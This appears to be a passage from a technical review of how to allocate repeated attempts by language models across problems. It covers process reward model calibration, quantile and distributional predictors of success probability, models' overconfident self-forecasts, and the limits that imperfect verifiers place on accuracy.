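The shortage was less severe with two other PRMs. Scores from Math-Shepherd led to 5.5 attempts per MATH500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 32.1%, compared with 38.0% using all 64. Scores from ReasonEval led to 4.9 attempts, but the shortage may not show in final accuracy here, because ReasonEval was poor at choosing the correct answer from a large set. R1-Llama-8B scored 63.4% with the reduced number of attempts and 53.0% with all 64.

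### Why PRMs overestimate

A PRM's score for a question does not depend on which model will attempt it. All six models therefore got the same number of attempts on MATH500, although their single-attempt accuracy ranged from 23% to 80%. Suppose one model solves a question 80% of the time and another solves it 20% of the time. A score of 0.8 is right for the first model and leads to three attempts if the target is a 99% chance of solving the question. The second model would have a 49% chance with three attempts and would need 21 to reach the target.

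The problems may also be harder than those the PRM learned from. Park and colleagues treat MATH500 as similar to the training data and AIME as outside it. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) reports a related pattern within MATH500: a search method guided by PRM scores improved accuracy strongly on the four easier levels but less on the hardest. The paper attributes the smaller gain to less reliable PRM scores on that level. This is plausible, but the hardest level would probably show smaller gains even with perfect scores, since the model may be unable to solve more of its problems.

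Scoring a question before any solution exists probably makes the overestimation worse. Process reward models learn to judge steps, often from labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. An empty solution contains no mistakes, so a score near 1 may mean only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Errors in both directions under the marginal-value rule

Overconfidence makes the marginal-value rule give attempts to the wrong problems, but it can't reduce the total number of attempts because the rule always uses its whole budget. Suppose the budget is large enough for every attempt that adds at least 0.005 to the expected number of solved problems. The table compares the attempts a problem would get if the rule used the true p with the attempts it gets from a wrong prediction.

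| True p | Predicted p | Attempts using true p | Attempts using predicted p | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 29 | 3 | 95% to 27% |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 69 | 12 | 75% to 22% |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 69 | 0 | 50% to 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 69 | 0% to 7% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 69 | none |

At this cut-off, a predicted p of about 1.4% gets the most attempts, 74. If the true p is above that value, overestimating it gives the problem fewer attempts. If the true p is close to zero, an overestimate can give the problem dozens of attempts it shouldn't have. Using the 69 attempts at the impossible problem elsewhere could have added up to a third of a problem to the expected number solved.

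Underestimates can also lose solutions here, as the third row shows. A problem whose prediction falls just below the cut-off gets no attempts, so no results can correct the prediction. Lowering every prediction to be cautious may therefore help under the target-probability rule but do harm under this one.

Ranking the problems correctly doesn't prevent these losses. In the earlier example, three problems have p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.005, and the budget is 30 attempts. If the predictions are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, the order is right but all three are too high. The marginal-value rule then assigns 3, 8 and 19 attempts and solves 1.54 problems on average. With the true values it would solve 1.90, and uniform allocation would solve 1.70.

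### Predictions that are right on average

Predictions can cause such losses even when they aren't too high overall. In the programming experiment described earlier, the batch allocator of Damani and colleagues did worse than uniform allocation at high budgets, although they describe their predictor as well calibrated. The problems came from TACO, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and the model was a version of Starcoder-15B trained on them. An attempt counted as correct if the program passed every test. The model failed every attempt at half of these problems, compared with 5% in the mathematics experiment, where the same allocator beat uniform allocation at every budget.

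Even a calibrated prediction can fail. Suppose ten problems all have a predicted p of 0.01, but nine are impossible and the tenth has p = 0.1, so the prediction is correct on average. With the same cut-off of 0.005, the allocator gives each problem 69 attempts, or 690 in total. The solvable problem has probably been solved long before its 69th attempt, and the other nine never will be. The average value of another attempt after the first k is actually 0.01 × 0.9^k, which falls below 0.005 after seven attempts. Seven attempts at each problem, or 70 in total, give a 52% chance of solving the solvable one.

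Grouping problems by predicted success kept Damani and colleagues' other allocator performing better than uniform allocation. It can also correct the mistake in this example if the allocator sets each group's number of attempts from measured results on held-out problems. Those results show that most problems in the group are impossible, which can't be seen from a single average of 1%.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

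An allocator without a trained predictor can ask the model to estimate its chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this for 1,140 short Python tasks and compared the estimates with the results of separate attempts. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate, although most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Overconfidence declined steadily with general capability among the Claude models but showed no trend in the other two families. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

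Forecasts for longer tasks are also too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models of the time 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes to several files. Before each attempt, a second copy of the model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked one large and two small models to forecast success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. They made 32 attempts at each task and compared the forecasts with the measured success rates. For their three models, the forecast in the table is the measured rate plus the reported average gap.

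| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% |
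| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% |

When the target is a 95% chance of at least one success, a task with a forecast of 99% gets one attempt, while a task with a true success probability of 0.22 needs 13. All three models' forecasts were lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder of the two command-line benchmarks, but their success rates dropped more, so the gap between forecast and success rate grew by two to three points.

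Errors on some individual tasks are larger than the averages. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of solving a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 made the same forecast for that task and solved it 26 times. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. If its true success rate on that task is 1 in 32, it needs 95 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, but the forecast would allocate only 16. Suvarna and colleagues call the small models' forecasts unreliable for allocating computation.

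Kaddour and colleagues also found that large errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and types of forecast, including those made during and after the attempt, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks put it below 30%. The forecasts made before the attempt also ranked tasks poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty ranges for the two better models extended down to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

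### Asking again after failures

Repeated failures should lower a model's forecast, as they lower the mean of a beta distribution. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine coding tasks in a row, each of which earned $1 if the model succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and they kept the results of earlier tasks in the prompt. Some models became less overconfident, but every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the end. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the tasks and earned more, although its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its expected profit stayed near zero.

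The evidence in this test came from other tasks, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to its own repeated failures at the same task. Still, an allocator can count those failures and update the estimate directly, so it has little reason to rely on a new forecast.

Forecasts made partway through a long attempt have similar problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during most attempts by GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Stopping an attempt when the model's confidence drops could therefore discard correct solutions about as readily as wrong ones.

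### When biased forecasts are still useful

Overconfident forecasts can still improve on uniform allocation. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* put models' stated chances of success into the marginal-value rule and solved more problems than uniform allocation did at various budgets. A probe on the model's activations also beat uniform allocation. Nguyen's results for self-rated difficulty, given earlier, were less favourable, but that system chose its answer by majority vote.

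*On Calibration of Large Language Models* also shows why an allocator should not rely on confidence in one particular answer. The researchers tested an ideal predictor, which was always right about whether one sampled answer was correct, and used its output as the estimate of p. On a problem with p = 0.1, this predictor gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The marginal-value rule then assigns one attempt or none, although the problem may need dozens. Allocating by the true success rates worked better at every budget tested. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, even an imperfect probe trained on success rates predicted the chance of success within 64 attempts much better than the ideal predictor, with a mean squared error of 0.013 compared with 0.154.

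Errors in the same direction are easier to correct than random ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models for the probabilities of outcomes in individual cases and found that, within one subject area, the answers were often consistently too high or too low. Measuring success rates on a sample of similar problems can reveal this bias. But correcting it doesn't improve the ranking of problems, so Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts on SWE-bench Pro, which stay close to 99%, would remain almost useless for choosing between tasks.

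## Calibrating the estimates and planning on a lower bound

The number of attempts a problem needs depends heavily on how low its success probability p might be, so an allocator needs more than a predictor corrected for average bias. Park and colleagues therefore retrained a PRM to predict a cautious lower value for p as well as a central estimate.

### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability q and a result s:

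Brier = average of (q − s)².

A Brier score can compare a forecast with a single attempt, scored 0 or 1, or with a success rate measured over several attempts. If p is 0.5, even a perfect forecast scores 0.25 against single attempts and 0.03 against rates measured from eight, because the results vary by chance. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same data.

For allocation, the main weakness of the Brier score is that it penalizes an error of a given size equally at every level of difficulty. Predicting 0.05 for a problem with p = 0.005 gives a squared error of only 0.002, but for a 95% target the problem gets 59 attempts instead of the 598 it needs. Predicting 0.6 for a problem with p = 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04, twenty times as large, but wastes only two attempts.

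The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the average result:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average q − average s|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin, so errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. A predictor that gives every problem the benchmark's average success rate has an ECE of zero, although it is useless for dividing a budget among problems. With ten equal bins, all predictions below 0.1 share one bin, so the ECE doesn't measure whether the predictor separates problems with p = 0.05 from those with p = 0.005.

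Park and colleagues also report two variants. The positive Brier score counts only overestimates, and the average calibration error gives every bin the same weight, however few predictions it contains.

### When an accurate average gives too few attempts

Planning on an average p can allot too few attempts even when the ECE is zero. Suppose half of the problems have p = 0.01, half have p = 0.39, and the predictor gives 0.2 for all of them. Its ECE is zero, but for a 95% target the rule gives each problem 14 attempts, which solve only 57% of the problems.

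In the earlier Beta(1, 9) example, planning on the mean likewise gives too few attempts, 29 instead of the 171 needed. An allocator can find the larger number by averaging the chance of success in N attempts over all the plausible values of p and choosing the smallest N for which the average reaches C. It can also plan on a lower quantile of p, such as the 10% quantile, which the true p has a 90% chance of exceeding.

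| Basis for a 95% target under Beta(1, 9) | p used | Attempts | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 29 | 76% |
| Median | 0.074 | 39 | 81% |
| 10% quantile | 0.012 | 256 | 97% |
| Whole distribution | all values | 171 | 95% |

With 171 attempts, the chance of success averages 95% but is much lower for some problems. With 256, it is at least 95% on nine problems out of ten. Neither approach can help much if the model may be unable to solve the problem at all. If the chance of that is above 5%, no number of attempts gives an average of 95%, so the number of attempts equals the cap.

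Cautious estimates can do harm under the marginal-value rule, which requires the average value of the next attempt. Suppose an attempt elsewhere would add 0.02 to the expected number of solved problems. If p follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution, each of the first 12 attempts on a problem adds at least that much on average. An allocator that used the 10% quantile of 0.012 as p would make no attempts, because even the first would appear to add less than 0.02.

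### Training a PRM to predict quantiles

Park and colleagues started with 500 questions from the MATH training set. The language model generated eight solutions to each question, then eight continuations from the end of each step in each solution. The measured success rate for each prefix was the share of its continuations that reached the correct answer. These rates depend on the language model, so each new model needs its own measurements.

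Collecting them takes a lot of computation. The researchers say solutions typically had 20 or more steps, which would mean at least 640,000 continuations for 500 questions. Even if the average continuation is half as long as a full solution, that is about ten times the computation needed for 64 attempts at every question. A system that sets the number of attempts before sampling could use just those 64 attempts per question, because it needs an estimate for the question alone, but it would then have only 500 training examples.

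The researchers replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate, then fine-tuned the PRM with LoRA. Each of the three outputs started at the PRM's original score, so training only had to learn a correction. They kept the original scores for choosing among finished answers, because that requires only a good ranking.

For quantile level β, prediction q and measured rate s, the training loss is

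loss = β·max(0, s − q) + (1 − β)·max(0, q − s),

averaged over the three levels. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.2 costs 0.18 and an underestimate of 0.2 costs 0.02. If q rises slightly, the loss grows by 0.9 times the increase for every measured rate below q and shrinks by 0.1 times the increase for every rate above it. These effects balance when nine rates lie above q for every one below, which makes q the 10% quantile. For the mixture of problems with p = 0.01 and p = 0.39, a predictor trained on squared error would settle at 0.2, while this loss would lead to 0.01 if the measured rates were exact.

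### Why rescaling the scores fails on AIME

Simpler calibration methods leave the PRM unchanged and convert each score into a new one. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides the two numbers from which the PRM computes its probabilities of "good" and "bad" by a constant. A large constant moves the score towards 0.5 but never past it. A question with a raw score of 0.99 therefore still scores at least 0.5 and gets at most seven attempts for a 99% target. Most AIME questions had raw scores that high, although the models rarely solved them.

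Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that maps raw scores to measured success rates. Histogram binning divides the scores into equal ranges and replaces each score with the measured success rate in its range. Both can lower a score as far as needed to match the data. But if a model solves 80% of the MATH questions with scores near 0.99, an AIME question with the same score also gets about 0.8.

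Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped when a PRM overestimated the chance of success in a similar way on most problems, as it did for Llama-3.2-1B, but generally failed on AIME. Their fine-tuned PRM did better, probably because it can use the text of the question and the partial solution to lower some scores more than others. But they fine-tuned it only on MATH problems, so its accuracy on other kinds of tasks would need a separate check.

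### What the guarantee covers

Park and colleagues prove that planning on a predicted quantile gives a chance of success of at least

C(1 − β̃),

where β̃ is a limit on how often the prediction exceeds the true p. It is at least as large as the nominal level β. With C = 0.99 and β̃ = 0.1, the guarantee is 89%. If the prediction is too high in 20% of cases, it falls to 79%.

When the prediction is no higher than p, which happens with probability at least 1 − β̃, the rule gives enough attempts to reach C. The overall chance of success is therefore at least C(1 − β̃). It is usually higher, because the bound counts every other case as a complete failure.

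The limit on β̃ comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on held-out data to bound errors on new data. For each held-out case, it calculates how far the prediction exceeded the measured rate, then finds an excess that only about 10% of the cases surpass. With this amount subtracted, new predictions are too high no more than 10% of the time. Park and colleagues leave their predictions unchanged and account for the difference through β̃, so the 10% output alone doesn't establish an 89% guarantee.

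The held-out and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. A predictor calibrated on MATH therefore has no guarantee on AIME. The theorem also assumes no cap on attempts. When success probabilities follow Beta(1, 9), a cap of 64 attempts limits the average chance of success to 88%, however cautious the estimate.

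The conformal result behind the theorem holds only on average across questions, although the theorem is stated for a given question. The 10% of cases where the prediction is too high could therefore all be hard problems, where overestimates do the most harm. Measuring how often predictions are too high separately for easy and hard problems would show whether this is happening.

### What eight continuations can measure

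If a prefix has p = 0.05, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail, so a measured rate of zero can't distinguish it from a prefix with p = 0. Ruling out p = 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 59 failures in a row, which is also the number of attempts the target-probability rule gives a problem with p = 0.05.

This noise also affects the lower quantile. Suppose every problem in a group has p = 0.2. Each problem has a 17% chance that all eight of its continuations fail, so the 10% quantile of the measured rates is zero, even though no problem has a p below 0.2. A predictor that fits the training data perfectly would then predict zero for every problem, and each would get the cap of 64 attempts, when 21 would be enough for a 99% target. The quantile is also zero for any other group whose problems all have the same p, up to about 0.25. With 64 continuations per problem, the 10% quantile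 for p = 0.2 would be about 0.14, which leads to about 31 attempts.

Park and colleagues acknowledge the noise in a footnote and suggest more continuations. The errors mostly lead to too many attempts, which reduces the savings on hard problems.

### Results with calibrated scores

Fine-tuning reduced the Brier score for all six models on both benchmarks. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.082 on MATH500 and from 0.289 to 0.072 on AIME. The average calibration error rose slightly for two models on MATH500, so the improvement wasn't as consistent as the paper says.

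Most of the large drop in Brier score on AIME could come from the PRM lowering all its scores, without learning to tell AIME problems apart. Qwen-2.5-7B solves about 9% of them per attempt, so a forecast of zero for every prefix would have a Brier score of roughly 0.09 or less. The reported Brier scores also use the 50% output, while the allocator uses the 10% output.

The next table gives accuracy with a 99% target and a cap of 64 attempts. "Used" is the adaptive method's average number of attempts as a share of 64.

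| Model | MATH500, adaptive | MATH500, all 64 | Used | AIME, adaptive | AIME, all 64 | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.2% | 47.6% | 64% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2% | 64.4% | 36% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 75.4% | 76.6% | 25% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.7% | 85.4% | 23% | 18.9% | 11.7% | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 80.4% | 82.4% | 34% | 12.2% | 18.3% | 97% |
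| R1-Qwen-7B | 85.7% | 86.4% | 31% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 96% |

On MATH500, the adaptive method lost between 0.7 and 2.2 points of accuracy and saved 36–77% of the attempts. With raw scores, accuracy had stayed close to that of a single attempt, so calibration fixed the shortage of attempts. But the table doesn't show how much of the saving came from adapting to each problem. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 15 attempts per problem, and giving every problem 15 might also have come close to 85.4%.

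On AIME, the method saved at most 9% of the attempts. Much of the difference in accuracy, whether a gain or a loss, is probably due to chance, because there are only 60 problems, each worth 1.7 points. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, got different scores under the two methods even though it used all 64 attempts under both.

Calibration helped less with Math-Shepherd, a PRM whose raw scores were less extreme. It lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 84.4% to 83.5% and raised the share of the full budget used from 8.5% to 10.5%. Qwen-2.5-1.5B also used more attempts and scored about a point lower. For Llama-3.2-1B, calibration raised accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but the share of the budget used rose from 8.5% to 64%.

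The researchers also compared planning on the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The 10% quantile consistently performed well, but even the 90% quantile often gave fairly high accuracy with far fewer attempts. A less cautious quantile is therefore worth testing when average accuracy matters more than a guarantee.

In beam search, calibrated scores sometimes gave higher accuracy with less computation. On MATH500, R1-Llama-8B scored 70.2% with a fixed number of continuations and 85.4% with an adaptive number, and the adaptive search used 40% as many generations. With Llama-3.2-1B, the adaptive search used only 1% fewer generations and scored 0.4 points lower. Each figure comes from a single run, and the fixed search was a weak baseline for R1-Llama-8B because it scored only three points higher than a single attempt.

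### Predicting the whole distribution with optimal transport

A PRM trained on three quantiles can't predict a 5% or 20% quantile without more training. The loss also treats each level separately, so the predictions can cross, with the 50% output higher than the 90% output for the same question. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems by learning a curve that gives every quantile from 0% to 100%.

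Ma and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions of single numbers, with movement measured by squared distance, the optimal map keeps values in order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution maps to the lowest tenth of the other. This map gives the quantiles of the target distribution. They compute it as the slope of a convex function. That slope never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross. The function also takes the PRM's hidden state as input, so the quantiles can differ between questions, and the PRM itself stays unchanged.

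The allocator then averages over M points on this curve and chooses the smallest N for which

(1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − pₘ)^N] ≥ C,

up to the cap. With enough points, this is the whole-distribution calculation that gave 171 attempts in the earlier example. The spacing matters at high targets. If the grid has 11 points and the lowest is zero, the average can never exceed 10/11, or 91%, so any higher target gives the problem the cap.

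Averaged over the six models, optimal transport reduced the Brier score by 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME compared with raw scores, while quantile regression reduced it by 25% and 47%. But this version of quantile regression was only a linear layer on the PRM's hidden states, without the fine-tuning that Park and colleagues used. The comparison also favoured optimal transport because it used the mean of the predicted distribution for that method and the median for quantile regression. The Brier score measures squared error, which the mean minimises. The MATH500 results include questions from the training data, so the AIME results are better evidence.

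Raising the target from 50% to 99.9% hardly changed the number of attempts with raw scores, but with the new estimates the number varied widely and accuracy rose steadily with it. Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B came close to their highest MATH500 accuracy with about 10% of the full budget.

Ma and colleagues caution that their method depends on how well the original PRM ranks solutions and is sensitive to changes in problem type. With the ReasonEval PRM, the method worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216. They warn that noise in the measured rates can harm calibration near zero. They tested the method only on mathematics.

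### Learning from counts of successes

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) account for the noise by training a model, BetaPRM, to predict a beta distribution for each prefix. The model learns from the number of correct continuations, K out of 16, instead of treating K/16 as the true success rate.

The model has two outputs, a mean μ and a concentration κ, which give the distribution Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ). Writing a and b for these two parameters, the probability of observing K successes in n continuations is

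(n choose K) × B(K + a, n − K + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. Training maximises this probability. A confident forecast near K/n scores well, a confident forecast far from it scores badly, and a less certain one falls in between. An added penalty lowers κ when μ is far from the measured rate.

If every problem in a group has p = 0.2, the best forecast is a narrow distribution around 0.2, even though some problems have no correct sampled continuations. With only eight continuations per problem, quantile regression on the same data would put the lower bound at zero.

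The concentration κ can greatly change the number of attempts needed. With a mean of 0.1, reaching a 95% target takes 33 attempts if κ = 100 and 171 if κ = 10. At κ = 1, it takes about five trillion, because much of the distribution lies extremely close to zero.

Li and colleagues use BetaPRM to compare solutions rather than to apply the target-probability rule. Their system starts with four solutions and stops if the best one's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, is still above every other solution's score plus its own margin. Otherwise, it takes the strongest competitor, cuts it at a weak or uncertain step, and generates four continuations from there, up to 16 candidates in total. Stopping early therefore means that the PRM's choice is unlikely to change, but the answer may still be wrong.

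On four benchmarks of problems with images, this method used 17–34% fewer tokens than making 16 full attempts and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The learned concentration contributed to the gain. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, BetaPRM reached 26.0% accuracy, while a standard PRM with √(μ(1 − μ)) as its measure of uncertainty reached 22.4% and used 27% more tokens. The main practical limit is that training needs the original counts. The researchers know of only one public dataset that includes them, and its problems all have images.

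BetaPRM's uncertainty estimates can't correct for a change in the language model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts:

q − p_new = (q − p_old) + (p_old − p_new).

Here p_old is the success probability of the model that produced the training data, and p_new is that of the model now making the attempts. The second part is the error described earlier, in which a score that is accurate for a strong model is too high for a weaker one.

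When Qiao and colleagues retrained BetaPRM, its average Brier score on four image benchmarks was 0.225, compared with 0.209 for a standard PRM. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs on individual benchmarks, and the test covers BetaPRM's mean but not its concentration. The result still suggests that predicting a distribution doesn't by itself make the mean more accurate.

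Their alternative, BayesianPRM, combines 20 predictions. It gives more weight to those that a second network rates as reliable, then shifts weight towards the lower ones. At the chosen setting, lowering a prediction by 0.1 increases its relative weight about sevenfold. This method reduced the average Brier score to 0.173. With the target-probability rule and a cap of 16, average accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 55.4% for BetaPRM and 54.9% for the standard PRM. The shift makes BayesianPRM's estimate more cautious, but its final output is a single number, which gives the allocator no measure of how much lower p might be.

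## When the verifier errs or only a learned score is available

Even when p is known exactly, it gives only the chance that an attempt is correct. The user receives the attempt that the verifier accepts, and an imperfect verifier may accept a wrong attempt before a correct one appears.

### Correct attempts and accepted attempts

Two error rates describe an imperfect verifier. The false acceptance rate, α, is the share of incorrect attempts that it passes as correct. The false rejection rate, β, is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. An attempt can be correct and pass, with probability p(1 − β), or be wrong and pass anyway, with probability (1 − p)α. The chance that the verifier accepts an attempt is therefore

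a = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α,

and the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

π = p(1 − β)/a.

Suppose p = 0.01 and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and rejects 98% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it then accepts about 10 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the accepted answers are right.

If the system returns the first accepted attempt, the chance that it returns a correct answer within N attempts is

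π × [1 − (1 − a)^N].

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so π is the upper limit however large the budget. Srinivasan Iyengar proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the system makes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted ones at random. The table shows the results for up to 64 attempts with α = 0.02 and β = 0.

| p | At least one of 64 attempts is correct | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
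|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | >99.9% | 98% | 2% | <0.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 85% | 15% | <0.1% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 3.5% | 71% | 26% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 73% | 27% |

The target-probability rule can't make up for this by adding attempts. With the same verifier, no number of attempts gives a 95% chance of a correct answer when p is below about 28%.

False rejections do less harm than false acceptances if they are independent between attempts. With a false-rejection rate of β = 0.2 and no false acceptances, a problem with p = 0.1 behaves like one with p = 0.08. Reaching a 95% chance of success then takes 36 attempts instead of 29, but the chance still approaches 100% as attempts increase.

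### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. For example, one function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

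Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the verifier accepted. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

The share of wrong programs among those accepted also grew with the number of attempts, although each attempt at a task has the same chance of success. This happens because easy tasks usually get an accepted program early, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks. In a simplified model with values measured for Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87), the rest are hard (p = 0.13), and the tests pass a quarter of the wrong programs. On the first attempt, 84% of accepted programs are correct. Hard tasks make up 83% of those that need a second attempt, and the share of accepted programs that are correct falls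 to 58% on that attempt and 42% on the third.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average, even if computation is free. In the actual data, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. For some models, including the Code Llama family, errors accumulated more slowly and the best limit was higher when wrong programs did relatively little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

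An allocator can include this cost directly. If a correct answer is worth v and a wrong one costs w, another attempt has positive expected value, before computing costs, only if

p(1 − β)v > (1 − p)αw.

If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers (α = 0.02) and never rejects a correct one (β = 0), an attempt has positive expected value only if its success probability p exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2% when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, and 7.4% when the penalty is four times the reward. A larger budget doesn't lower these thresholds.

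The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and most of the errors came from tasks with weak tests, so the best attempt limits, which were five or fewer, don't apply to other systems. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### Errors that repeat

Iyengar later measured α, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with the model's ability. On the same Python benchmark it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, so error rates measured with one model don't carry over to another. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are less reliable, because α is measured over wrong programs and reliability over accepted ones. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and α = 1.5%, and a strong one has p = 0.9 and α = 31%. The strong model makes so few mistakes that 97% of its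 accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% for the weak model.

An average α can also be misleading because false acceptances cluster. Iyengar found no false acceptances on most programming-contest tasks but many on a few. Suppose every problem has p = 0.01 and α averages 2%. If α is 2% on every problem, the ceiling is 34%. If α is 20% on one problem in ten and zero on the rest, the average ceiling is about 90%, and nearly all the wrong answers come from the problems with poor tests. Improving those tests would help more than changing the allocation.

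False rejections can also cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 among an answer checker's errors on eight attempts at the same question, so the eight attempts carried about as much information about errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strong for answers such as fractions, roots and intervals, and near zero for simple formatting differences. If a checker can't read the form a correct answer takes, it may reject every correct attempt, and the problem will look impossible even if the model often solves it.

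Asking several judges doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar had eight language models judge answers to MATH-500 problems and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote over several judgments lowers the ceiling on accuracy if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. On MATH-500, going from one judgment to nine raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger relative increase than the rise from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers. The extra judgments changed final accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

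On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judgments reduced false acceptances by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy at 64 attempts. A forecast that assumed the same judge error rates for every question predicted a gain of 10 points, which was too high because the judges' reliability varied with difficulty. Extra judgments also use computation that could go to other problems. *VStress* (2026) includes this tradeoff in the allocation decision and counts a repeated check as worthwhile only if the better verdict adds more than the items the budget no longer covers would have.

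### How verifier errors affect informed allocation

Bae added random verifier errors to the replays on four hard workloads and gave the policies no information about them. The table shows how many points Thompson Sampling with a history prior gained over round-robin, which gives each unsolved problem one attempt in turn. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem.

| Workload | No errors | α = 1% | α = 2% | α = 5% | β = 20% | Wrong answers under round-robin, α = 5% |
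|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | +11.1 | +10.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 | +12.1 | 79% of problems |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | +11.7 | +8.8 | +7.3 | +0.3 | +11.6 | 78% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 | +4.7 | 62% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | +3.3 | +2.7 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +3.1 | 79% |

A false acceptance rate of 2% removed about 40% of the gain, and 5% removed almost all of it. Rejecting a fifth of the correct attempts made little difference.

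The gain disappears because false acceptances remove impossible problems from the pool. At α = 5%, the verifier accepts a wrong answer to such a problem after 20 attempts on average, and round-robin then stops working on it, so knowing in advance that the problem was impossible no longer saves many attempts. If α and β are equal across problems, the best order is still to start with the problem with the highest p, because the next attempt gives a correct acceptance with probability p(1 − β).

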